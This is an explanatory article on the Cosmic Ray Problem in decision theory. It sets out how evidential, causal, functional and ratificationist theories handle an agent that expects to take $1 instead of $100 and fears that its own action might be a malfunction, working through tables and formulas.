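# The Cosmic Ray Problem: deciding when one's own action may be a malfunction

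## The puzzle and the ideas needed to state it

The Cosmic Ray Problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. An agent can take one of two sums of money, with no penalty for taking the larger. But a stray particle from space can strike the agent's brain or circuits and make it do something it did not choose. Suppose the agent is nearly certain that it will take the smaller sum. If it then takes the larger one, the most likely explanation is a malfunction, and malfunctions are expensive. Under one well-established theory of rational choice, the agent should therefore take the smaller sum.

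The name and usual wording come from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) by Yudkowsky and Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They use the puzzle to argue against evidential decision theory and for their own theory.

### The dilemma

An agent can take either $1 or $100, but not both. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do "the opposite of what she would have done otherwise". If she finds out that this has happened, she will need a hospital check-up that costs her $1,000. Which sum should she take?

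Yudkowsky and Soares let dollars stand for utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, so her wealth doesn't change how bad the hospital bill is for her. A cosmic ray separates her *decision*, which is what her deliberation selects, from her *performed act*, which is what her hand then does. The two normally coincide. Pairing each possible decision with each possible act gives four outcomes.

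| Decision | Does a ray reverse it? | Performed act | Check-up | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take $100 | No | Takes $100 | None | $100 |
| Take $1 | No | Takes $1 | None | $1 |
| Take $1 | Yes | Takes $100 | $1,000 | −$900 |
| Take $100 | Yes | Takes $1 | $1,000 | −$999 |

In the table, she notices every reversal. The original wording requires the check-up only if she learns of the ray, and it may also be unclear what doing the opposite of what one would have done means in practice. The table follows the reading that the forum writer shminux (2018) gave in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, in which she decides on one sum, tries to take it, ends up with the other and realises this afterwards.

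The rows can be compared by the act performed or by the decision made. Taking the $100 is better by $99 whether or not the ray struck, since the agent gets $100 rather than $1 if she is healthy and −$900 rather than −$999 if she is not. But in the rows where the ray struck, an agent who decided on the $1 does better than one who decided on the $100, because the ray causes her to take the $100 instead. Deciding on the $100 is therefore better overall only because rays are rare.

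The dilemma as stated doesn't specify which sum the agent expects to take. Yudkowsky and Soares add the supposition that the agent, whom they call Eve, has a model of the world implying that she almost always takes the $1. The puzzle is the dilemma together with that belief, and much of the later argument is about whether anyone could reasonably hold the belief.

### An agent inside its own environment

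The physics is realistic. In the 2003 Belgian election, a voting computer in Schaerbeek gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes, which is exactly 2 to the power of 12. The experts who examined the case suspected that a single bit had flipped spontaneously, an error usually attributed to a cosmic ray.

The idea that an agent's own choice could also be a malfunction fits badly with most formal models of choice. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses buttons, and he can treat the game as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can think about the game without thinking about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same sort of parts as the rest of it. They call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and agents like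 Emmy "embedded".

The best-known mathematical model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, developed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, then chooses the course of action with the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable, meaning no program could run it, so it cannot appear as an object in any of the environments it considers.

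Nothing that happens in the game, including a cosmic ray, can make Alexei press a button he didn't mean to press. The game's designers could make the left button move his character to the right once in a million presses, but that would be a rule of the game, which he could learn and plan around. The environment can't interfere with AIXI's choice of action either. That action is by definition whatever maximises a certain formula, and the environment takes it as input but plays no part in calculating it. Emmy's calculation, however, is a physical process in the world, so anything that disturbs the matter it runs on can change its result.

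The puzzle depends on two further consequences of embedding. First, Emmy's action is a fact about her environment, so she can have beliefs about it beforehand, much as she can about the weather. Second, the state of her machinery helps determine what she does, so her action is evidence about that state.

### Probabilities, and two theories that use them

A *prior* is the probability an agent gives to something before seeing the relevant evidence. Two priors matter here. The *ray probability*, ε, is the chance that a ray reverses her decision, assumed here to be one in a million. Her *self-prediction*, q, is the probability she gives to deciding to take the $100. Suppose for now that she has no idea what she will do, so q is one half. The probability that she takes the $100 is then q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε, which is also one half.

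The *conditional probability* of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, or P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). To find the probability that a ray struck, given that she takes the $100, we divide the probability that she decided on the $1 and a ray reversed it (0.5 × 0.000001) by the probability that she takes the $100 (0.5). The result is one in a million, the same as before, so if an agent has no opinion about what she will do, her act is no evidence about whether a ray struck.

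The division is undefined if P(B) is zero. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent may take $5 or $10 and knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $5. The probability of anything given that she takes the $10 is then 0/0, so she cannot compare the two options by this method. Certainty about one's own action is enough to cause this, even without a cosmic ray.

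The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* defines *expected utility* as the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability of the state of the world that leads to it. If she decides on the $100, the expected utility is 0.999999 × $100 + 0.000001 × (−$999), or a little under $99.999. The definition requires the states to be independent of the acts. That condition is hard to apply here, because taking the $100 cannot cause a cosmic ray but can, given the right prior, be strong evidence of one. The two main theories of choice differ over which of these facts should count.

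According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it. In effect, she chooses the act that would be the best news. When q is one half, a ray is equally unlikely given either act, so taking the $100 is worth $100 − 0.000001 × $1,000 = $99.999 and taking the $1 is worth $0.999. She therefore takes the $100, and no puzzle arises in this case.

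Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects and ignore what the act indicates about its own causes. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the usual method, which relies on Judea Pearl's mathematics of causal graphs. The agent draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which one point stands for her action. To evaluate an act, she cuts every arrow leading into that point, sets the point to that act and works out the effects. Here the arrows to cut are the ones from her decision and from the ray. With those arrows cut, the ray keeps its prior probability whichever act she considers, so each act has the same expected hospital cost of a tenth of a cent, and she compares $100 − $0.001 with $1 − $0.001.

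These figures match EDT's, but the two sets differ when q changes, because only EDT's depend on q. If q drops to zero, she takes the $100 only when a ray makes her do it. The conditional probability of a ray given that act is then one, so the EDT value of taking the $100 is −$900 and that of taking the $1 is $1. This is Eve's position, or the limiting form of it. She therefore takes the $1, which makes her expectation about herself correct.

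### Where the puzzle came from

The cosmic ray was first used in this argument to defend EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with an agent who is certain that she will take the $1, a case for which they cite the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's 1977 work. She cannot evaluate taking the $100 because, as in the five-and-ten problem, she would have to divide by a probability of zero. The standard reply is that nobody ought to be so certain. A cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the $100, so the probability is not quite zero and she can do the division. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this reply, but in their dilemma Eve then calculates that taking the $100 would lose her $900.

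Soares and Fallenstein made the argument in a 2014 technical report, at least three years before it got its name. Their version has a machine instead of a patient and no dollar figures. They first observe that in a deterministic world, any act the agent will not perform has probability zero. Adding chance, they say, does not help much. Suppose an agent is almost certain to choose the worse option and would choose the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. Given that it takes the better option, it would pay a significant sum to have someone reset it, so evidential reasoning may rank the worse option first. They argue that conditional probabilities depend on facts about what could actually cause the agent to act in a certain way, and that those facts have no bearing on what *would* happen if it did.

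The philosopher David Lewis made the same complaint in 1981, when he accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", that is, of choosing acts because they are evidence of good outcomes rather than because they cause them. His example was Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The agent may also take a second box containing $1,000. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, while CDT recommends taking both, and philosophers disagree about which is right. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem does not show it, because other theories, including the one proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, also recommend taking only the closed box.

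Critics of EDT could therefore use a case in which nobody wants to defend its answer. The traditional candidate was the smoking lesion, in which a hidden defect causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and an agent following EDT gives up smoking to avoid evidence that she has the defect. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" of EDT replies that an agent who can feel her own craving already has that evidence, so lighting the cigarette adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is too confused to be worth keeping, and they promise less contrived cases, including the Cosmic Ray Problem, that raise the same issue and are immune to the tickle defence. But they argue for this immunity only in a companion case about blackmail. It is less obvious in the Cosmic Ray Problem, because an agent who could observe her own decision before her hand moved would seem to have evidence very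 like the craving in Eells's defence.

There is hardly any disagreement that Eve should take the $100. An agent following CDT takes it, and so does one following *functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of the function that her decision procedure computes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone warning a CDT agent and an FDT agent that, purely by statistical coincidence, they take the $100 only when cosmic rays hit them. Both agents dismiss the warning and take the $100, which makes the warning false. The same warning comes true if it is given to Eve. The dispute is over which theory can explain why taking the $100 is right, and whether the fault in Eve's reasoning lies in her rule for choosing or in what she believed about herself before she applied it.

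The argument moved to online forums in 2018. shminux thought there was no real difficulty, because if one lists the possible worlds and weights them by probability, attempting to take the $100 is the better choice as long as the chance of a ray is under 50 per cent. The calculation is correct, but it evaluates what Eve attempts, while EDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it evaluates what she does. It therefore doesn't explain why evaluating what she does goes wrong. One reply to the post compared the problem to a known weakness of logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements, which behave unpredictably when one conditions on something very rare. Others blamed Eve's beliefs rather than EDT. They argued that if she is confident that she will take the $1, and good reasoning would lead her to take the $100, then her model of the world was wrong from the start.

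In 2021 Alex Appel claimed to dissolve the problem using infra-Bayesianism. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* entry describes this as a theory of reinforcement learning that Appel and Vanessa Kosoy built on imprecise probability. Appel's proposal changes how an agent updates on her own act, which makes the $100 the better option without changing Eve's beliefs.

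## How expecting to take the $1 makes it look best

Eve's conclusion depends on five premises, and most of the remedies that people have proposed give one of them up.

1. She has probabilities for her own acts, just as she has for everything else in her environment.
2. A ray may produce the act she performs, in which case it is not the act she decided on.
3. She is nearly certain that she will decide on the $1.
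4. She ranks the two acts by conditioning on performing each of them.
5. Apart from the act itself, she has no evidence of what she decided.

An embedded agent has beliefs about its own acts and is exposed to interference. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) assumes both. Its everyday example of an act that is also evidence is looking at cat pictures, which may be both a way of procrastinating and a sign of bad air in the room.

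The possibility of interference matters to the argument even though its probability is tiny. The forum post *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* proves that the two theories allow exactly the same choices under certain conditions. The agent must know how it will choose while it is weighing its options, it must give every act at least a small probability, and its choice must be the only direct cause of its act. The act then gives the agent no evidence about what led to its choice, because it could only reveal the choice itself, which the agent already knows. A cosmic ray is a second direct cause, so the proof doesn't apply. If an agent knows it decided on the $1 but finds the $100 in its hand, that is evidence of a malfunction, and the better it knows its own decision, the surer it can be that it has malfunctioned.

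The premise about evidence is that when Eve considers the $100, she supposes only that her hand takes it. If she also supposed that she had decided to take it, she could rule out a ray, because a ray would have made her take the $1 instead.

### The probability of a ray, given the act

Eve can come to take the $100 in two ways. She decides on it and no ray strikes, which has probability q(1 − ε), or she decides on the $1 and a ray reverses her decision, which has probability (1 − q)ε. This assumes that a ray is equally likely whatever she decides. Dividing the second probability by the sum of the two gives the probability that a ray struck, given that she takes the $100:

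P(ray given takes $100) = (1 − q)ε / [q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε]

The formula for the $1 is the same with q and 1 − q exchanged:

P(ray given takes $1) = qε / [(1 − q)(1 − ε) + qε]

Since a ray costs her $1,000, the EDT value of each act is the amount she takes minus $1,000 times the probability of a ray given that act. The values below assume that ε is one in a million.

| Self-prediction q | Chance of a ray, given that she takes the $100 | EDT value of taking the $100 | EDT value of taking the $1 |
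|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/2 | −$400 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1/11 | $9.09 | $1.00 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | $99.00 | $1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $99.999 | $0.999 |
| 1 | 0 | $100 | −$999 |

These probabilities are easier to understand as odds. Before Eve acts, the odds of a ray are ε to 1 − ε. Learning that she took the $100 multiplies those odds by (1 − q)/q. When q is one half, the multiplier is one and the odds stay the same. When q is one in a million, the multiplier is 999,999, which is just enough to raise a one-in-a-million event to an even chance. The multiplier depends only on how unlikely Eve thought it was that she would decide on the $100, not on any facts about radiation or circuits.

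In the bottom row, the agent is certain of deciding on the $100. She correctly ranks it first, but by a margin of $1,099, when choosing it over the $1 is really worth only $99 to her. The margin is too large because taking the $1 would now be a sign of a cosmic ray. Conditioning on the act favours whichever act the agent already expects.

### Two expectations that confirm themselves

Suppose Eve can follow her reasoning to its end and then adjusts q to match. If q starts at one half, she ranks the $100 first, sees that she will choose it, and raises q to one. She still ranks the $100 first, so her expectation and her decision agree. If q starts at zero, she ranks the $1 first, and her expectation and decision agree again. *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* compares these self-consistent choices to equilibria in game theory, in which no player has a reason to depart from what the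 others expect.

The acts also tie at some value of q between the two ends. An agent that decided on the $100 at random, with exactly that probability, would match its own expectation too. But a slight change in q would send the agent to one end or the other, so there are only two expectations it could settle into.

Suppose ten million agents expect to decide on the $1 and therefore do. Cosmic rays reverse about ten of these decisions. Those ten agents take the $100, pay the hospital and end up $900 worse off, while all the others have $1. A statistician who surveyed the group would find that everyone who took the $100 had lost money. If ten million agents instead expect to decide on the $100, about ten of them end up with the $1 and a hospital bill, and the rest have $100. Neither group finds evidence against its expectation, yet the second is richer by about $99 per agent.

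The smoking lesion lacks this circularity. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99 per cent of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, against 1 per cent of everyone else, and smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent while escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The link between smoking and the lesion is a fact about a population, which the agent learns from medical statistics. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, another forum post, objects that this makes the problem ill-posed, because agents who follow EDT have no inclination to smoke in that situation, so a link found among other smokers need not hold among them. That objection doesn't apply to Eve, because her own expectation creates the link between the $100 and rays, and the link holds for exactly the kind of agent she is. It would disappear if she came to expect to take the $100, whereas a smoker couldn't alter the medical statistics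 by changing her view of herself.

### How nearly certain she has to be

The two acts tie when the extra risk of a hospital bill cancels out the extra $99. When q is tiny, the chance of a ray given that she takes the $1 is negligible, so the tie comes where the chance of a ray given that she takes the $100 is 99/1,000, or 0.099. Putting this into the formula and solving for q gives

q/(1 − q) = [ε/(1 − ε)] × (1,000/99 − 1)

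Because q and ε are very small here, this is close to q = 9.1ε. With a ray probability of one in a million, the $1 looks better only if Eve thinks the chance that she'll decide on the $100 is below about one in 110,000.

For other sums of money, the threshold is roughly ε times the bill divided by the gain, minus one, where the gain is the extra money from the better act:

threshold for q ≈ ε × (bill/gain − 1)

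If the bill is under $99, there is no trap at any value of q, because taking the $100 would leave the agent better off even if she were certain it was a malfunction. If the bill is $1,000,000 and rays are as rare as before, every agent who puts her chance of deciding on the $100 below about 1 per cent falls into the trap. So the range of q that produces the trap is narrow in the original dilemma largely because a check-up is cheap. An agent that regarded its own corruption as a disaster could fall into the trap with ordinary doubts about what it would do.

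The five-and-ten problem has no cosmic rays. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, a forum post that proposes a repaired version of EDT, describes the bad expectation there as extremely unstable, because the agent's conditional estimates become perfect as soon as it gives any probability to taking the $10. The formula gives the same result, since the threshold is zero when ε is zero. The cosmic ray was meant to rescue EDT, but it makes the bad expectation more robust, because her doubt about what she will decide must now be larger than 9.1ε to correct it.

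If q were picked at random between zero and one, Eve's would almost never land in the lowest nine millionths of the range, but an agent with any self-knowledge doesn't get its q at random. It may know its own source code and be able to reason about what it would do, or it may know from experience how such decisions usually turn out, as *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* points out. Either kind of knowledge tends to push q towards zero or one. If an agent's program is deterministic and the agent correctly works out that it will decide on the $1, then q should be zero, the lower edge of the range.

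Everitt and colleagues face a similar tension. They assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, but they also require its model of the environment to leave some uncertainty about every action, so that conditioning on any action is possible. Any positive probability is enough. The ray supplies one, because at q = 0 Eve still takes the $100 with probability ε. Her model therefore meets the requirement, and she still takes the $1.

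Experience can also bring an agent below the threshold. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has not happened in n trials, gives 1/(n + 2). By that rule, an agent that had decided on the $1 every time on 110,000 earlier occasions would be just inside the trap. A program that made a thousand such choices a second would get there in less than two minutes. But an agent that had used EDT from the beginning, with an open mind about itself, would have taken the $100 the first time and never built up such a record. The habit has to come from somewhere else, perhaps from a time when the agent followed another decision rule or when taking the $100 carried a penalty.

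This is the best argument for blaming Eve's beliefs instead of her decision theory, since EDT sustains the bad expectation but needn't have produced it. Reading the source code doesn't fully settle the matter either. The program's decision and q depend on each other, so an agent that works through the code can find two consistent answers. EDT takes the agent's probabilities as given and offers no way to choose between the two answers.

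Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint about their blackmail case, crediting the philosopher James M. Joyce. They say EDT can't claim to be the right theory of choice if its followers do well only when someone identifies the best act for them and trains them to believe they will choose it. In the blackmail case the training would have to be complete, because the agent escapes only if she assigns exactly zero probability to paying. In the cosmic ray case, Eve only has to think the chance that she will decide on the $100 is slightly more than one in 110,000. The complaint is weaker here, but it still applies, because an agent with a firm and accurate view of itself may have no grounds for even that much doubt.

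### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Eve's probabilities all describe the world accurately. If a friend knew that she had settled on the $1 and then saw her pick up the $100, the friend would be right to drive her to the hospital. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agent's model is accurate in the respects that matter to the agent, because they want to study problems that come from planning rather than from poor modelling. Eve's model is accurate in this sense, if only because she acts on it.

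So the fault must lie in Eve's prior, in how she uses the conditional probability, or in both. The reason to blame the prior is that the same method gives the right answer for almost every other value of q. But Eve's expected payoff from deciding on the $100 is the same whatever q is, so it seems odd that her ranking should depend on q.

Isaacs and Levinstein reject EDT, but they state the case for conditioning well. If someone wants to know how much utility she would get from an act, she should look only at the possible worlds in which she performs it. The probability of any hidden fact in those worlds is its probability given the act. This is hard to object to in general, but it causes trouble in Eve's case. When q is zero, every world in which she takes the $100 is one in which she decided on the $1 and a ray changed her action. She can't learn from those worlds what would happen if she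 decided on the $100, because she doesn't decide on it in any of them.

Their own counterexample to EDT suggests that a better prior wouldn't solve the problem in every case. A prisoner called John knows that his captors have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture him. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with probability 90 per cent if he is to be tortured and 10 per cent if he isn't. His captors erase his memory after the first round. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that the light is red in any later round too, and he is certain that he would decide the same way each time.

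John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his probability of being tortured is 0.9. If he pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged himself. Such a light is weaker evidence of torture, so the probability falls to between 0.5 and 0.9. EDT therefore advises him to pay, although paying does nothing to prevent the torture. EDT gives this advice however likely he thought he was to pay, as long as he wasn't certain either way. The calculation relies on a contested view of how to update when one doesn't know which round it is, and Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that a rival view would remove the effect.

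Soares and Fallenstein blame the use of the conditional, which they say may contain "spurious correlations" about what could in fact cause the act. The correlation between rays and the $100 is real, because rays do make agents like Eve take the $100. It is spurious only as a guide to choosing. Eve would need no ray to carry out a decision to take the $100, so nothing would keep the correlation in place if she made that decision. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that an agent following EDT wrongly imagines that all the correlations between her act and her environment would persist, even where no mechanism would make them do so.

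The multiplier (1 − q)/q is the spurious part of the formula. It belongs in the calculation when someone is explaining an act Eve has already performed, because the less likely she was to decide on the $100, the more reason there is to look for another cause. But Eve applies it to an act she is still considering.

Some links between an act and a malfunction should count, however. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, some of whose actions need more computation than others. If working out how to take the $100 put a heavy load on the agent's circuits, deciding to take it would raise the chance of a fault, and the agent should allow for that. Conditioning on the act gives a single probability of malfunction, which combines faults the choice would cause with faults that would only explain it, so an agent with only this number cannot tell how much of it to ignore.

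They raise the overheating agent as a difficulty for CDT rather than EDT. Cutting the arrows into the agent's action removes the spurious correlation, but a diagram that treats the action as a single node leaves out the individual transistors, where the heat arises. A more detailed diagram would include them, but then it isn't obvious which part is the action and where the cut should go.

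## Judging the decision instead of the performed act

Eve gets the wrong answer because she supposes that her hand takes the $100 and then works out what else would be likely. She could suppose instead that she *decides* to take it. Several proposals make changes like this, altering only what she evaluates or how she evaluates it. She keeps the same single prior, including a self-prediction near zero.

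### The calculation by decisions

In the original outcome table, Eve ends up with −$999 when a ray reverses a decision to take the $100 and −$900 when it reverses a decision to take the $1. The two decisions are therefore worth

deciding on the $100: 100(1 − ε) − 999ε = 100 − 1,099ε

deciding on the $1: 1(1 − ε) − 900ε = 1 − 901ε

Deciding on the $100 is better by 99 − 198ε dollars, which is positive whenever ε is below one half. With a ray probability of one in a million, the difference is about 0.02 cents less than $99. Her self-prediction q doesn't appear in either line. A ray is equally likely whatever she decides, so conditioning on her decision leaves the probability of a ray at ε.

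shminux arrived at the same 50 per cent threshold in *Decisions are not about changing the world*, but left the hospital bill out of the sums. Without it the decisions are worth 100 − 99ε and 1 + 99ε, and the gap between them is unchanged. A critic on the forum asked what general rule allowed this, and what would happen if the bill were $999 for someone who chose the $1 and $1,000 otherwise. Once the bill has gone, the critic thought, so has the challenging part of the problem. This objection has an easy answer, which is to keep the bill in. If it depends in the critic's way on the sum she ends up with, the lead becomes 99 − 197ε, and the $100 still wins for any ray probability up to slightly more than one half.

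The critic also complained that shminux had reinterpreted the problem before counting any worlds, by reading "the opposite of what she would have done otherwise" as an attempt that fails. This complaint is harder to answer. Anyone can group the same four outcomes by the sum Eve ends up holding, weight them by her prior and get Eve's answer. Listing the possible worlds favours the $100 only if someone groups them by attempt, and shminux's own view of choice makes that grouping harder to justify. On that view, deciding means discovering which possible world one lives in. Eve would also discover this by finding the $100 in her hand, and for her it would be a bad world.

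So the calculation restates the puzzle unless a follower of EDT has some reason to evaluate decisions. Jeffrey's own framework offers one in its condition that an act must be "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases", which Skyrms (1990) quotes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. Deciding to take the $100 meets this condition, but taking it doesn't quite, because a ray may intervene. Mullen (2018), in a doctoral thesis, argues more generally that an agent's options are decisions. But Skyrms points out that picking out which propositions meet Jeffrey's condition requires causal judgment, and this is a difficulty for EDT because part of its appeal was that it did without causes.

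Conditioning on decisions fails when q is exactly zero. The cosmic ray still gives Eve a small chance of *taking* the $100, but no chance of *deciding* to take it, so she is back to dividing by zero, which the ray was introduced to prevent. The method works for any q above zero, however small. This is still an improvement, since Eve's original method fails whenever q is below about 9.1ε.

### Ratifiable decisions

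Jeffrey tried a different repair in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). The agent still evaluates performed acts, but she does so on the supposition that she has already made her final decision. An act is *ratifiable* if no alternative looks better once she supposes that she has decided on it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, gives an exact definition. Let a* be the decision to do a, and let V(b given a*) be the value of performing b for someone who decided on a. Then

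a is ratifiable if V(a given a*) ≥ V(b given a*) for every alternative b.

The definition makes sense only if an agent can decide on a and then do b. Jeffrey's examples of what could cause this include a stroke and a secretly administered dose of sodium pentothal, the so-called truth drug. An agent that changes its mind and does b doesn't count, because its final decision was b.

Newcomb's problem shows how he meant the test to work. Suppose an agent has finally decided to take only the closed box. The predictor has almost certainly filled it, so if she then took both boxes by a slip, she would have the million and the extra $1,000. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, the closed one is almost certainly empty, and taking only that box by a slip would lose her $1,000. Taking both is therefore ratifiable, and a follower of EDT who applies the test makes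 the same choice as a follower of CDT.

In Eve's dilemma the only slip is the ray, so the values are these:

| Supposed final decision | Value of taking the $100 | Value of taking the $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $100 | $100 | −$999 |
| Take the $1 | −$900 | $1 |

If Eve supposes that she has decided on an act, that act comes out better than the other, so both are ratifiable. This holds for any value of q, provided that both decisions have some probability. The bad expectation therefore passes Jeffrey's test along with the good one. Jeffrey summed up his rule as "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen", and Eve expects to be someone who has chosen the $1.

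The test succeeds in Newcomb's problem because the slip is harmless and gives no evidence about the closed box, but Eve fears the slip itself. Whenever the loss from failing to carry out a decision is larger than the gain from the better option, an agent who applies Jeffrey's test will ratify whatever she has decided.

Jeffrey lost confidence in the test while finishing the 1983 edition, because of a case the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had suggested. Two prisoners must each choose whether to confess, and each expects the other to choose as he does. They get four years each if both confess and one year each if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Ordinarily, a slip by one prisoner is no evidence about the other. A prisoner who has decided to confess therefore expects the other to confess, and would get ten years instead of four if he slipped and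 stayed silent, so confessing is ratifiable. In van Fraassen's version, whatever makes one prisoner slip probably makes the other slip in the same way. If a prisoner decides to confess but stays silent, the other is probably silent too, and he would get one year instead of four. Confessing is no longer ratifiable and silence is, although Jeffrey still thought confessing was the right choice.

Sobel finds the shared slip hard to believe and offers a more natural example, which is closer to the cosmic ray. He is in a cinema and wants popcorn, but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. If and only if there is popcorn, the word "popcorn" appears on the screen, too briefly to be noticed consciously. He is suggestible, so he thinks he will go to the lobby only if the signal has influenced him. If he finally decides to stay in his seat but then finds himself walking to the lobby, the signal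 has probably overcome his decision, so there probably is popcorn. Going is therefore ratifiable and staying is not, even though staying is sensible for someone nearly sure that there is no popcorn. Like a ray, the signal produces an act in spite of the decision and is also evidence of something the agent cares about. The right choice fails Jeffrey's test here because the signal is good news, whereas the wrong choice passes in Eve's case because a ray is bad news.

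Skyrms defines ratifiability differently, and under his definition taking the $1 is not ratifiable for Eve. He separates acts from the states of the world that the agent can't influence. The agent supposes that she performs an act, revises the probabilities of those states, and compares all the acts using the revised probabilities. Suppose Eve takes the $1, and let r be the resulting chance that a ray has struck. Taking the $1 is then worth 1 − 1,000r and taking the $100 is worth 100 − 1,000r, so the $1 is worth $99 less whatever r is. If she supposes instead that she takes the $100, the chance of a ray is different but still the same for both acts, so the $100 is again worth $99 more. The philosopher Schwarz describes ratifiability as a constraint that people added to CDT in the early 1980s, and Skyrms's version belongs to that tradition. It excludes the $1 only by making the causal assumption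 that Eve's act cannot influence whether a ray has struck.

Even Skyrms's test can approve an inferior option. In his "Nice Demon" case, a demon has predicted which of two acts an agent will choose and has arranged a reward for her if the prediction is right: 1 for the first act, 2 for the second. If she supposes that she chooses the first, she infers that the demon prepared for it, so switching to the second would bring her nothing. Both acts are ratifiable, so she can settle on the poorer one. She has a good reason to stick to it, because her reward depends on matching the demon's prediction. Eve has no comparable reason, because she can take the $100 whatever she expected to do.

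### Knowing one's own motives

Eells's tickle defence works for smokers because, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the craving *screens off* smoking from the lesion. Given the craving, the lesion is equally likely whether or not the person smokes.

A ray that strikes after the decision doesn't act through Eve's desires. She prefers $100 to $1 whether or not it strikes, so examining her preferences leaves the probability of a ray at one in a million. If she then supposes that her hand takes the $100, the probability rises as before. Observing her decision doesn't help either. That evidence resembles the smoker's craving, but once she has seen herself decide on the $1, it makes the $100 look worse, as in the second row of the table for Jeffrey's test.

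Sobel describes a more elaborate version of Eells's defence. The agent calculates the values of her acts, leans towards one, treats that inclination as new evidence, and recalculates until nothing changes. Eells argued that by the end she would regard her acts as independent of anything they don't cause. Sobel grants this for the sake of argument and shows that the defence would still fail in the popcorn case. In Eve's dilemma, what Sobel grants is false, because a ray is equally likely given either act only when q is one half. Each round of recalculation that moves q further from one half makes the unexpected act stronger evidence of a ray.

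In a related result, Skyrms proves that no process of deliberation meeting two conditions can bring the evidential and causal values of the acts together from every starting point as the agent approaches her decision. The conditions are that the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, and that nobody can exploit the agent's changing opinions by selling her bets that are certain to lose money overall. The proof uses the Nice Demon case, where the evidential values stay at 1 and 2 throughout, but the causal value of whichever act she rejects is zero at the end. Eve's two values also diverge. As q approaches zero, the evidential value of the $100 approaches −$900, while its causal value stays a tenth of a cent below $100.

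Jeffrey later suggested, in a chapter called *Decision*, that the way an agent's probability judgments change can show whether she sees one event as promoting another or as a mere symptom of it. In Eve's case, the probability of a ray given that she takes the $100 shifts whenever her self-prediction shifts, which would not happen if she thought taking the money caused rays. The probability of a ray given her decision stays at ε. So even someone who avoids talk of causes has a sign that the act is only a symptom, although she needs to consider more than one value of q to see it.

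Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about the Cosmic Ray Problem, at least against Jeffrey's own test. They claim that such cases are immune to the tickle defence, and they extend that claim to ratification.

### Cutting the arrow from the ray

CDT still evaluates the performed act, but by its efficacy in producing good outcomes and not by its auspiciousness as a sign of them, to use the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Once a causal reasoner has cut the arrows into Eve's act, nothing connects it to the ray. In Pearl's notation, where do(takes $100) means setting the act by hand,

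P(ray given do(takes $100)) = P(ray) = ε

whereas the ordinary conditional probability, P(ray given takes $100), is close to one when q is close to zero. The arrow from the ray to the bill stays in place, so she still allows for the bill at its normal probability.

The same answer comes out without a diagram. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes causal expected utility as

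U(A) = the sum over K of P(K) × u(A, K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on her act. For Eve there are two relevant hypotheses, one with a ray and one without. Taking the $100 is worth (1 − ε) × 100 + ε × (−900) = 100 − 1,000ε, and taking the $1 is worth (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (−999) = 1 − 1,000ε. The weights are the plain probabilities of the hypotheses, with no conditioning on the act, so the difference is exactly $99 for every q and every ε.

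Yudkowsky's *Causal decision theories* describes the procedure in more physical terms. One imagines the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward. In Eve's case, this gives an odd result when q is near zero. The universe at that moment almost certainly contains an Eve who has decided on the $1 and has not been struck by a ray, so changing only her act gives a world in which her hand takes the $100 although she decided otherwise and nothing interfered. This outcome is not among the four in the original table, yet almost all the value of the $100 in the causal calculation comes from it. A causal decision theorist can accept this, because the imagined world serves only to isolate what the act would bring about.

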